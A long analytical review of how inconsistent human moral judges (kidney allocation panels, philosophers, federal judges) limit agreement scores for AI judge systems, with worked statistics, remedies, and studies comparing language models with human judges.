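The best evidence that people do have a settled way of weighing one moral consideration against another comes from Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner, saving soldiers on both sides. In most scenarios, participants could choose a compromise that sacrificed some civilians and saved some of the soldiers. Across 21 scenarios, the researchers varied how many soldiers were at risk and how many of them each civilian death would save.

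They then checked whether each person's choices satisfied a condition from economics called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. It works as follows:

1. Write each outcome as a pair of numbers, civilians spared and soldiers saved. More of either is better.
2. If a person chooses x when y was on offer, or when something better than y was on offer, the choice reveals that x is at least as right as y.
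3. If the person chooses x when something better than y was on offer, the choice reveals that x is strictly more right than y.
4. GARP forbids any chain of choices that reveals x to be at least as right as y, directly or through other outcomes, if another choice reveals y to be strictly more right than x.

In one of the study's scenarios, the options (in millions) are (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 7). In another, they are (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4) and (0, 6). A violation arises if somebody picks (1, 3) from the first set and (0, 6) from the second.

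- The first choice rejects (0, 7), which is better than (0, 6). So (1, 3) is more right than (0, 6).
- The second choice rejects (1, 4), which is better than (1, 3). So (0, 6) is more right than (1, 3).

This person gave up four million soldiers to spare a million civilians, then refused to give up two million for the same gain. No fixed way of weighing soldiers against civilians could produce both choices.

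With 21 scenarios, a person can violate GARP up to 152 times. Simulated people who answered at random made a median of 61 violations, and those who responded to the changing numbers as the participants did on average, but made each choice independently, still made 45. Of the real participants, 71% to 78% made none, depending on whether the story described the civilians or the soldiers as willing to take part in the war. Some of them always spared every civilian, which makes a violation impossible, but even among people who chose compromises, 58% to 64% made none.

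The psychologist Joshua Greene has disputed what the study implies about how the mind resolves dilemmas. His model explains moral conflict as a contest between emotion and deliberate reasoning. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reply to Greene* that no version of that model can produce compromises that satisfy GARP, and say that Greene does not dispute this point.

People's coherent choices about the war are compatible with the kidney results, because the war study lasted about 15 minutes. It shows that people can apply one set of weights throughout a sitting, but not that they would apply the same weights a week later. Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind ranks outcomes for the dilemma at hand and that this ranking fades afterwards. If so, a panel member could choose coherently on both Monday and Thursday and still give the kidney to a different patient each day. Keswani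 and colleagues found a slow drift between sessions that fits this idea, although the drift was weak. The war study also involved only two quantities, while a kidney pair may involve eight features that people have never had to weigh against each other.

### What a single round of answers cannot show

The studies compare different things, so their percentages do not measure a single quantity called human inconsistency:

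| Study | What differed between the answers | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues | The time and the order of patients and features; the person, in a separate comparison | One judge over time, mixed with order effects; disagreement between judges |
| Keswani and colleagues | The time and the order of patients and features | One judge over time, mixed with order effects |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | The week and the characters' names | One judge over time |
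| Schwitzgebel and Cushman | Wording or order, across groups of people | The effect of wording and order |
| Horvath and Wiegmann | Wording, across groups of people | The effect of wording |
| Guzmán and colleagues | The number of lives at stake | Whether one judge's trade-offs fit together in one sitting |

The participants in the kidney studies were members of the public, not transplant doctors, and had nothing at stake. Doctors might be more consistent because they know the medical facts, but framing affected the philosophers' judgments despite their expertise.

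Existing datasets usually don't show how consistent each human judge was. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) observe in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks for generated text don record whether a rater would give the same rating again. Researchers in fields such as essay grading and clinical diagnosis routinely report this consistency. Some benchmarks include several raters per item, but that only measures how much raters disagree with each other. Without repeated answers from each rater, a panel split of 63 to 37 in favour of option A could mean that two groups hold firm, opposing views, or that everyone leans slightly towards A and wavers.

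A kidney panel could measure its members' consistency with little extra work. Suppose ten members each judge 60 of their pairs again some weeks later. The builders leave 30 of the pairs exactly the same, and in the other 30 they reverse the order of the patients or reword the descriptions. The unchanged pairs give 300 comparisons between a judge's first and second verdicts. If the answers were independent, that would be enough to measure a 15% rate of change to within about four percentage points. The real margin would be somewhat wider because answers from the same person are not fully independent. If the members change their verdicts on 15% of the unchanged pairs and 25% of the altered ones, and the two sets are equally difficult, the extra ten points come from the changes in wording and order.

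## What inconsistent judges do to an agreement score

If panel members sometimes change their verdicts, even a perfect model of the panel will fail to match some verdicts. The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement any system could reach given how much the judges vary, and it depends on why they vary. A perfectly consistent system gets the best score when judges waver at random, but not when the wording of a question changes their verdicts in a predictable way.

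### Judges who waver at random

The people whom Boerstler and colleagues questioned about patients A and B gave their usual answer about 86% of the time. Suppose that a panel member departs from the usual answer purely by chance. A system that always gives the member's usual answer then matches the member 86% of the time. A system that also departs from that answer at random 14% of the time matches the member only 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76% of the time, because they agree when both give the usual answer or both depart from it.

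The member's own answers on two occasions also match 76% of the time. The steady system therefore agrees with the member more often than the member does. (The figure for the real participants was nearer 80%, because some of them wavered much less than others.)

No intermediate amount of wavering helps. If the system gives the usual answer with probability s, its agreement is

sq + (1 − s)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + s(2q − 1).

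Since q is above one half, this rises with s and reaches its maximum, q, when s is 1.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove a similar result for a panel in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. A system that always gives the majority verdict matches the rest of the panel at least as well as any single member does, because a member who votes with the majority gives the same verdict as the system, and one who votes against it agrees with fewer of the others than the system does. For graded ratings, the best system gives the mean.

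Haldar and Hockenmaier suggest treating people's agreement with themselves as an upper bound on the self-agreement to expect from model judges. That bound is too low when the inconsistency is random, because the best system would judge the same case the same way every time.

The ceiling, which is the highest agreement with a member that a system can expect, can't be determined just from how often the member gives the same answer when asked twice. If the two answers match 76% of the time and the member is equally inconsistent on every pair, the ceiling is 86%. If the member is instead certain about 52% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the other 48%, the answers still match 76% of the time (0.52 + 0.24), but the ceiling is only 76%. Asking each question more than twice would show which case the builder faces.

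The ceiling also depends on the mix of cases. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, average stability was about 99% on the three easy pairs and 87% on the three divided ones, so a system fitted to each person separately would have a ceiling of about 93% on a test set with equal numbers of easy and divided pairs. A single system for everyone could match at most 63% of the answers about patients A and B. Builders who report 80% agreement should therefore say which ceiling applies.

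### Graded ratings

If the panel rates the strength of each patient's claim on a scale, random error lowers the correlation between its ratings and the system's. Suppose a member's rating X is a steady view T plus an error that has nothing to do with T or with the system's rating S. The error makes X more spread out but doesn't make it move with S, so

r(S, X) = r(S, T) × √(reliability of X).

Here r is a correlation, and reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from T. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. If the system's ratings also contain random error, the right-hand side must also be multiplied by the square root of their reliability.

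In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of sacrificial dilemmas, ratings from two successive weeks correlated at 0.66. If that figure is the reliability of one week's ratings, no system's ratings could correlate with them at more than √0.66, or about 0.81. A system that reached 0.65 would correlate with people's steady views at about 0.65 / 0.81 = 0.80.

This correction assumes that changes in people's judgments between the two weeks are noise. If some people changed their minds for good reasons, the reliability estimate is too low and the corrected correlation overstates the system's agreement with the judges. Builders should therefore report the uncorrected correlation as well.

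The same square-root relationship holds for kappa in simple cases. If the member from the earlier example chooses each patient equally often, chance agreement is 50%. The kappa for the member's self-agreement is then 0.52, and the steady system's kappa with the member is √0.52, or 0.72. Agreement between two people is therefore a baseline that a system can exceed.

Han and colleagues found that four of 54 models agreed with their human raters unusually well, with kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, compared with 0.801 between two people. They call these models "super-consistent" and say the pattern could mean either better reliability or oversimplified judgment. The label is confusing because it refers to the models' agreement with people, not to whether they repeat their own answers. If the raters shared one view and made independent errors, a system that had learned that view could reach roughly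 √0.80, or 0.89. The four models scored above the human baseline but well below that ceiling.

### Judges whose verdicts follow the wording

Now suppose that the judge doesn't waver at all but responds to wording. The judge and the system each give one dependable verdict under each of two wordings. The judge's verdict changes between wordings on a share f_j of pairs, the system's changes on a share f_s, and both change on a share b. Their average disagreement over the two wordings follows in a few steps:

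1. Only the judge's verdict changes on f_j − b of the pairs, and only the system's on f_s − b. Exactly one of the two changes on f_j + f_s − 2b.
2. On each of those pairs, one party picks the same patient twice and the other picks each patient once. They agree under exactly one wording, so the pair counts as half a disagreement.
3. On every other pair, they agree under both wordings or under neither. Call the share on which they agree under neither w.
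4. The average disagreement is therefore (f_j + f_s − 2b)/2 + w.
5. Since b cannot exceed the smaller of f_j and f_s, the first term is at least |f_s − f_j|/2. Since w cannot be negative, the average disagreement is at least |f_s − f_j|/2 as well.

If the judge never flips, this reduces to the f/2 bound. If the judge flips on 24% of pairs and the system never does, they disagree on at least 12% of answers, so their agreement cannot exceed 88%.

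A judge with q = 0.86 also gives two different answers 24% of the time, which makes it easy to compare the two causes.

| System | Judge wavers at random | Judge follows the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 86% | At most 88% |
| Changes as often as the judge, but independently or on the wrong pairs | 76% | At most 76% |
| Changes exactly when the judge does | Not achievable | Up to 100% |

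A system that flips at the right rate still does worse than one that never flips if all its flips fall on pairs where the judge is steady. By the formula in step 4, flipping improves agreement only if more than half of the system's flips fall on pairs where the judge also flips in the same direction.

The disease problem that Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave to philosophers shows how large the effect can be. When the outcomes were described as people being saved, 32% chose the gamble; when they were described as people dying, 79% did. A system that always chose the gamble would match (32 + 79)/2 = 55.5% of the philosophers' answers. A system that chose the safe option under the first wording and the gamble under the second would match (68 + 79)/2 = 73.5%. An agreement test with both wordings would therefore give a system 18 extra points for reproducing a framing effect. A test with only one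 wording would not reveal the effect, and the system that always gambled would score 32% or 79%, depending on which wording the tester used.

The 88% limit applies to the recorded answers whatever made them change. If a judge who wavers at random answers each wording once, the two answers differ on about 24% of pairs, the same as with a framing effect of that size. No system can learn to predict random changes, though one could learn to predict a framing effect. To find out whether a better system could close the gap, builders have to ask the judge about the same wording again.

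### Remedies and what they assume

Builders can improve the verdicts they score a system against, or compare the system with something else. Each remedy works only if the judges vary in a particular way.

The simplest is to ask each judge more than once and use the most common answer. With q = 0.86, the majority of three answers is the judge's usual one with probability

0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 ≈ 0.95,

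so the ceiling rises from 86% to 95%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which fails if the judge remembers the earlier answer, and that the judge hasn't changed his or her mind in the meantime.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found a similar benefit for model judges that checked summaries for factual errors. Taking the majority of three runs raised one model's accuracy against human labels from 69.8% to 72.3%. Turning off the randomness made its answers repeatable, but accuracy was only 69.3%, so the repeatable answer is evidently not always the one the model would give most often.

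Some builders might prefer to ask the judge twice about each pair and drop the pairs on which the answers conflict. With q = 0.86 on every pair, the remaining verdicts would be the judge's usual ones 97% of the time. In practice, the dropped pairs would mostly be close calls, so the score would measure the system's performance on easy cases.

Another remedy is to pool several judges, which assumes that they share one view and make separate mistakes. If 63% of people would choose patient A and 37% patient B, the majority of a randomly selected panel of 11 would choose A about 82% of the time. A larger panel would choose A more reliably. But if the 37% hold a firm opposing view, the larger panel only outvotes them more often, and a high score for agreeing with its verdict doesn't measure how well the system represents them. Pooling also doesn't remove a framing effect that most of the judges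 share. The majority view among the hundreds of philosophers changed with the wording.

An alternative to improving the verdicts is to compare the system with a person it might replace. Calderon and colleagues leave out one human rater at a time and check, for each item, whether the system or the absent rater matches more of the remaining raters. A tie counts as a win for both. They then test whether the system's share of wins is no more than a set margin below the rater's. The margin allows for the lower cost of software and is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. The system passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

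A model can pass the test on a dataset where its raw agreement is low and fail on one where it is higher. In one dataset, crowd workers sorted the relationship between two words into 16 types, and two workers agreed only 33% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the test while matching the majority on just 39% of items. In another dataset, experts compared chatbot conversations and agreed with each other 66% of the time. GPT-4o matched their majority on 68% of items but failed, though each expert had judged only about 80 items, which makes the test less sensitive.

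This remedy assumes that another judge of the same kind would be good enough. If the panel's members share one view and each has q = 0.86, a replacement member would agree with another member 76% of the time. A system could pass at that level and still be ten points below the ceiling. Inconsistent judges can also make a good system fail, because they make the comparisons so variable that the test can't detect its advantage.

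In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version for datasets in which different people judged different items. They draw several human verdicts per item, usually three, and measure agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, as kappa does. They then replace one of the human verdicts with the system's and measure agreement again. The system passes if they can be confident that the replacement hasn't increased disagreement by more than 10%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score can fall by up to 0.02 if the human verdicts score 0.80, and by up to 0.048 if they score 0.52.

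Across 20 datasets, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, or 35%. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 47%. In many of these passes, the model's verdict increased agreement, as expected if people waver at random. If three people with q = 0.86 choose each patient equally often, replacing one of them with a system that always gives their usual answer raises average agreement from 0.52 to about 0.65.

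The test depends on what the raters have in common, so Omar and colleagues recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2. A system can also pass while misrepresenting a small group, so they propose a separate test within each group for such cases. Neither version would detect a mistake that the system shares with the raters.

The last remedy is to let judges mark more than one answer as acceptable. Otherwise, a panel member who would be content with either patient still has to name one. Suppose members feel this way about 30 of 100 pairs and always pick the patient who has waited longer when forced to choose. One system also picks that patient in those 30 pairs but gets seven of the clear pairs wrong. A second system gets every clear pair right but picks the patient with the shorter wait in the 30. With forced choices, the first system scores 93% and the second 70%. If members can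 mark both patients as acceptable, the first still scores 93%, but the second scores 100%.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that this matters on real tasks, based on 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The model judge chosen by its agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using sets of acceptable answers. For the main comparison, the researchers reconstructed those sets from existing single answers by assuming how many people would also have accepted a different one, so the 31% depends partly on that assumption.

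A kidney panel could mark the sets directly. Its members would need to distinguish "either patient would be fine" from "I can't decide", because only the first means that both answers are right. A member who marked both patients as acceptable on every pair would give any system a perfect score.

Attempts to adjust scores for disagreement among judges predate these tests. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues proposed a "disagreement deconvolution" in 2021 to make performance scores more realistic. Work for *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, a shared task on learning from people who disagree, cites their proposal.

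### A study that comes close

Few researchers report both agreement with people and self-consistency for the same cases. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) reports both in an appendix, for 100 everyday dilemmas with two options each, such as whether a teacher should report a friend who bullies students. Three people chose an option from the description alone, then chose again after reading a bad consequence of each option. Fourteen models answered with and without the consequences.

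The models matched the majority's first choice on 62% to 88% of dilemmas. They gave the same verdict with and without the consequences on 73% to 97% of dilemmas, except for Gemma 2 9B, which scored 100% but on only nine dilemmas. For four models that answered nearly every dilemma, the table compares each model's answers with the choices people made from the same information.

| Model | Matches people without consequences | Matches people with consequences | Keeps its verdict |
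|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 76.8% | 75.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0% | 78.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 79.0% | 67.0% | 73.0% |

Grok kept its verdict most often but did not match people more often than Llama or Claude did. The margin of error on each figure is about eight points, which is too large to rank these three models. Qwen changed its verdict most often, and its agreement with people was 12 points lower with the consequences than without them.

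All of these scores are hard to interpret because the three people often disagreed with each other. Each pair made the same choice on only 65% to 69% of dilemmas, which implies that all three agreed on 49 of the 100 dilemmas before reading the consequences and on 52 afterwards. On the rest, one person's change of mind could have reversed the majority, so a model that disagreed with the majority might have sided with a reasonable minority.

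The study also can't show whether the models changed their verdicts on the right dilemmas. The consequences add information, so a changed verdict may be a sensible response rather than a framing effect. The people answered both versions, but Shafiei and colleagues don't report how often each person's choice changed or on which dilemmas. Nobody answered the same version twice, so we don't know how often answers would change at random. Some rows of the results are also based on few answers. GPT-OSS-20B, the model at the top of both ranges, gave usable answers to both versions of only 58 dilemmas.

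In their main experiment, Shafiei and colleagues either stated a person's gender and race directly or had the model work them out from a logic puzzle. Using the puzzle raised the rate at which models turned against that person by an average of 4.4 percentage points, but raised the rate at which they turned in the person's favour by only 0.9 points. People did not judge the puzzle versions, so this experiment also lacks a human flip rate to compare with the models'.

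### Measuring both standards on the same cases

A panel could fill these gaps with an experiment of modest size:

1. The builders choose 100 pairs of patients that are not in the case base and write two descriptions of each, which differ only in ways the panel has called irrelevant.
2. Every member judges both descriptions of every pair, then judges them all again some weeks later. That makes 400 answers each, fewer than the 600 that Boerstler and colleagues requested from each participant.
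3. The system answers each description several times, and the builders take its most common verdict.
4. The builders record the panel's majority verdict for each description in each round, then sort the pairs by whose verdict changed.

With more than two descriptions per pair, the builders would need a separate table for each kind of change. Here are some invented results for one kind:

| | System keeps its verdict | System changes its verdict | Total |
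|---|---|---|---|
| Panel keeps its verdict | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Panel changes its verdict with the wording | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Panel contradicts itself on the same wording | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The 12 pairs in the third row have no dependable verdict, so the builders should report them separately. Two rounds of judging are not enough to identify every such pair. If the panel's verdict on a pair is a coin toss, the two rounds will still agree for each wording a quarter of the time, and half of those cases will look like a framing effect. Finding 12 coin-toss pairs therefore suggests that about four more are in the first two rows, two of them among the 18 apparent framing effects.

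On the other 88 pairs, the panel flips on 18 and the system on 16. These rates are so similar that the lower bound on disagreement, |f_s − f_j|/2, is only about 1%. But the panel and the system flip together on just six pairs, which leaves 22 pairs where one flips and the other doesn't.

To calculate agreement, the builders also need to know which patient each side chose. Suppose that on the 60 pairs where both are steady, they choose the same patient on 54. Suppose also that on the six pairs where both flip, they flip in the same direction on four. The 88 pairs have 176 answers, of which the system gets 138 right, or 78%. Its 38 wrong answers have different causes:

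- Twelve come from the six pairs on which the panel and the system steadily choose different patients. The system has probably misunderstood what the panel values there.
- Ten come from pairs on which only the system flips. A consistency check without human judges would find these pairs.
- Twelve come from pairs on which only the panel flips. A consistency check would find nothing wrong with the system there.
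- Four come from the two pairs on which they flip in opposite directions.

If the builders made the system perfectly steady, and it settled on the panel's verdict in all ten pairs where only the system flips, it would gain ten right answers. It would lose two on the pairs where both flip, because a steady system can match only one of the panel's two verdicts on each. Its agreement would rise to 146 out of 176, or 83%. A system that matched the panel on those ten pairs and also reproduced all of the panel's framing effects would reach 93%.

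## Whether a system should copy, correct or report its judges' inconsistencies

In the invented results for 88 kidney pairs, a system that reproduced the panel's framing effects matched 93% of its answers, and a perfectly steady system matched 83%. Those ten extra points come from giving the kidney to a different patient when somebody rewords the form, which few hospitals would want. When judges' verdicts conflict, a builder can have the system do one of three things:

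- Copy the inconsistency, by giving whichever verdict the judges would give on that day or with that wording.
- Correct it, by settling on one verdict for every version of the case.
- Report it, by telling users that the judges' verdicts conflict and asking the judges to decide.

The right choice depends on what caused the conflict, and the verdicts often don't reveal the cause.

### A slip or an exception

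Suppose in March a panel member compares two patients. Patient D would gain 12 years from a transplant and patient E would gain eight, but E has waited three years longer. The member chooses D. In June the member compares another pair with the same figures, except that the patient in E's position also looks after a disabled brother. This time the member chooses E.

The two verdicts could mean that the member was tired in June and misread the numbers, or that the member believes people who care for a relative should come first and had no occasion to say so in March.

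A little arithmetic shows what the verdicts can contribute. Assume that the choice of D was the member's settled view, and that the member slips on 14% of close pairs, a rate within the range that Boerstler and colleagues found. If caring for a relative is enough to reverse the choice, the June verdict had an 86% chance of occurring. If caring makes no difference, it had a 14% chance. By Bayes' rule,

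odds of an exception after June = odds before June × 0.86/0.14 ≈ odds before June × 6.1.

A builder who first thought there was a 10% chance that caring mattered should now put it at 41%, and one who started at 50% should put it at 86%. The verdicts only multiply each builder's starting odds by 6.1, so one builder could reasonably discard the June verdict as a slip while the other writes a new rule.

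Asking again helps. If the member has forgotten the June pair and chooses E a second time, the more sceptical builder's estimate rises to 81%. But even a hundred identical answers would show only that the brother affects the verdict, not whether the member thinks the brother should affect it or would be embarrassed to learn that a sympathetic detail had swayed them.

### What each view recommends

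| Cause of the conflict | Match the judges | Treat like cases alike | Remove the judges' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse of attention | Give the usual verdict | Give the verdict that fits the other decisions | Give the verdict the judge would stand by |
| Framing effect | Follow the wording | Give one verdict for every wording | Give the verdict the judge reaches after seeing both wordings |
| Considered change of mind | Follow the newest verdict | Apply the new view to everyone from a set date | Follow the new view if good reasons led to it |
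| Unstated exception | Copy it once it is predictable | Copy it once the judge states the reason | Copy it if the judge endorses it |
| Disagreement among judges | Give the majority verdict, or the split | Adopt one policy for all patients | Keep the disagreement unless discussion would end it |

On all three views, a system should not copy its judges' lapses. Nobody can predict a random slip, so even a builder who cares only about agreement does best with a steady system. Professional judges also treat tiredness as a hazard. Training for new judges covers how hunger and fatigue can affect decisions, as Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, a law professor, discuss in a 2025 conversation in the *ABI Journal*. The views differ only about lapses already on record. A system scored by matching loses one match for a mistaken verdict, but if the system follows precedent, the same mistake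 can decide many later cases, so the panel should formally withdraw it.

The views differ most on framing effects. If the panel's verdict depends on whether a form gives the chance of success or the chance of failure, strict matching requires the system's verdict to depend on it too. Treating like cases alike rules this out, but it doesn't determine which of the two verdicts to keep. On the third view, the system's verdict should depend on what the members would decide if they saw both descriptions.

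Some framing effects may be reasonable. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that a doctor may describe a treatment positively or negatively in light of the alternatives, so the wording gives the patient information. This doesn't apply to a form that software fills in from a template, because the choice of template gives the panel no information about the patient. A builder can safely remove the framing effect there, provided the panel chooses the replacement verdict.

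Keswani and colleagues ask which preference an AI system should follow when somebody's view changes: the earlier one, the later one, neither, or perhaps an average. They say this depends on whether the change is arbitrary or reflects new values. A system meant to match the panel's judgments would follow the newest verdict, since that is what the panel would say now. A panel can change its view and still treat like cases alike, as courts do. Caputo cites the US Supreme Court's description of following its own precedents as a norm but not an "inexorable command". But a panel that overrules itself should apply the new view to every later patient, not only to the one who prompted the change.

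The third view needs evidence that the change was an improvement. Coming later doesn't show that a judgment is better, since few of the reversals that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong studied came from reflection or discussion. The new judgment should replace the old one if the change lasts and also appears in other pairs where the same reason applies.

A system that matches verdicts can learn an exception that nobody has stated, but it may learn the wrong one. From the June verdict, it might conclude that disability in the family matters, when the member cared about who would look after the brother. If the member states that reason, the next patient who cares for a relative can benefit too.

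Some exceptions depend on facts that the case base leaves out. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews, six of the 20 people lacked confidence in their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients might change those decisions. In their later survey, people who finished all five sessions ranked the features by importance and described their strategy in their own words. Such questions are an easy way to look for unstated rules. A builder could compare the descriptions with the weights fitted to a person's choices and ask about the mismatches.

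When panel members disagree with each other but each gives the same answer every time, no individual has made an error that the system could correct. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes training a specialist model for each of several legal judges, using that judge's past decisions, and a general model on many judges' decisions, then comparing the models' outputs on the same case. With one model per panel member, a builder could predict a split on a new pair without asking the members. The members should all judge the same training pairs, or differences between the models might come from the cases they learned from. The best response to a predicted split is to report it, because choosing a side means deciding whose values count.

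### An appeal that judges and a language model both decided

An experiment with professional judges shows how far the standards can diverge. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. Each judge received one of four versions, in which the precedent either supported or opposed the lower court's decision and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic in legally irrelevant ways. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's traits.

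In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have far surpassed. Law students also took part in an earlier version.

| Group | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Rates of upholding the decision differed by 45 percent |
| Law students | Strong | Little or none |
| GPT-4o | Strong | Little or none |

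Tech.co's news report *Study* says the students followed precedent 85% of the time and GPT-4o more than 90%. If those rates were the same whichever way the precedent pointed, reversing the precedent changed the share of decisions upheld by about 70 percentage points for the students (85 − 15) and more than 80 for GPT-4o (90 − 10).

The federal judges' results are less precise because each side of a comparison had only about 15 judges. The margin of error is around 30 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the precedent. But when researchers later gave an international appeal to 299 judges from seven countries, they could still barely detect an effect of precedent.

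Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the model Claude wrote and they edited, describes their several attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like the federal judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

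GPT-4o failed by the matching standard, but it treated like cases alike better than the professionals did, because it gave the same result to two defendants in the same legal position. Posner and Saran nevertheless think it was probably the worse judge. They argue, in passages that Norton and Rapoport quote, that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. They also observe that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and few people think students make better judges than professionals.

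The comparison with students is weak evidence. Experience may teach judges when a rule leads to injustice, but it may also make them overconfident about their instincts. Judges could be better than students overall and still be worse at ignoring how likeable a defendant is. Jason Willick, a *Washington Post* columnist whom Norton and Rapoport also quote, suggests that the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom, and that the two may be the same.

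The federal judges' written reasons make the dispute harder to settle. Spamann and Klöhn found that the reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. The judges may not have noticed that these characteristics influenced them, or they may have known that they couldn't defend the influence in writing. A case-extension system trained on their verdicts would learn to favour sympathetic defendants, while one trained on their reasons would learn to follow precedent, although both would be based on the judges' own decisions.

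The experiment can't show whether the judges would have defended the difference, because each of them saw only one defendant. A researcher could test this by showing judges both versions after they had ruled. Sympathy would look like an intended exception if most said that the two defendants deserved different outcomes, and like a bias if most were dismayed by the difference.

### The follow-up with a clearer legal answer

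Posner and Saran's 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a question on which the law gives more definite guidance. A driver injures a friend in an accident while giving them a lift, and the court must decide which state's law applies. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that the study compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a fixed rule or a looser standard.

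GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time. The human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

The study counted every departure from the law as an error. That is fair when a fixed rule applies, and misreading the facts is always an error. But a looser standard gives judges some discretion, so a departure may be a deliberate use of it, as Posner and Saran acknowledge. If discretion explained most departures, they should have been much more common under the standard than under the rule. The judges followed the law somewhat less often under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, so discretion and mistakes both remain possible explanations.

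The same distinction applies to allocating kidneys. If a panel has adopted a fixed rule, such as giving priority to anyone who has waited ten years, the system should apply it even when a member forgets to. But if the panel has only said that it wants to help "the patient in greatest need", a surprising verdict may be part of how the panel works out what need means.

### Inconsistencies that the judges don't share

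The case for copying also assumes that the system's inconsistencies are the judges' own. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. In their first study, with 285 American participants and 22 dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for inaction over action) than people did.

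In the second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues also varied whether choosing a given action meant answering "yes" or "no". All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could change which action they chose. People did not show this tendency. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the difference persisted in more natural dilemmas. GPT-4o's result suggests that developers can avoid the problem, and newer models may have less of it.

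Suppose a hospital has provisionally assigned a kidney to patient A when patient B joins the list. It could ask a system either of two questions:

- "Should we move the kidney to B?" If the system answers "no", A keeps it.
- "Should we leave the kidney with A?" If the system answers "no", B gets it.

Suppose the system moves the kidney to B in 30% of such cases under the first wording and 50% under the second. This 20-point gap is the yes–no bias, so the verdict changes with the wording in at least 20% of cases. If the panel's verdicts never change with this wording, the system must be wrong on at least 10% of its answers. To check for omission bias too, the builders would swap the patients so that B holds the kidney at the start.

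The panel would probably share some of the omission bias, though less strongly, and none of the yes–no bias. People's inconsistency therefore does not excuse a system's. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", which is unlikely to sway a panel much. In law, *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that the format of a question could reverse a model's reading of a legal text, and that models' readings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Builders should correct inconsistencies of this kind whichever view they hold, because they do not reflect any judge's verdict.

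### Arbitrary treatment, designers' choices and delay

The main argument for copying the judges' inconsistencies is that the hospital appointed the panel to make these judgments and gave the software's builders no authority to overrule them. But patients suffer from any arbitrary verdicts that the system copies. Software can also repeat the same mistake for thousands of patients, whereas panel members may notice it and stop.

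A defender of matching should change position if the members disown their inconsistencies. Builders could test this by showing the members 50 pairs on which their verdict changed with the wording and asking whether they stand by the difference. If the members reject the difference on 45, a system that copies those verdicts is extending something they don't regard as their judgment. If they defend it on 45, they evidently think the wording matters, and the builders were wrong to treat it as irrelevant.

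Correcting inconsistencies is fairer to patients, but it lets the system's builders decide what counts as an error. Dentella and colleagues argue that removing a bias doesn't make a system neutral, because somebody must choose what replaces it. They suggest that developers might keep the biases that work well in practice, but concede that deciding what works well is a value judgment.

Replacing inconsistent judges with a consistent model doesn't avoid this choice. In a 2025 study, John Rizner and Matthew Krzus asked several models whether to break a contract when doing so would be economically efficient (abstract in Private Law Theory, *Rizner and Krzus, 'The AI's Philosophy of Contract'*). On identical cases, the share of answers recommending a breach ranged from 3.9% for one model to 100% for another. Both models were very consistent, so anyone who chose one of them would also be choosing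 a theory of contract.

A builder can measure how much the corrections depend on who makes them. Two teams could independently correct the same set of panel decisions, and each could train a system on its corrected set. If the two systems disagreed on a fifth of new pairs, the outcome for many patients would depend on which team made the corrections, and someone who favours removing errors should want the panel to approve each type of correction. There would be a more basic objection to removing errors if members' careful verdicts changed from month to month as often as their quick ones, because the system would have no settled judgment to recover.

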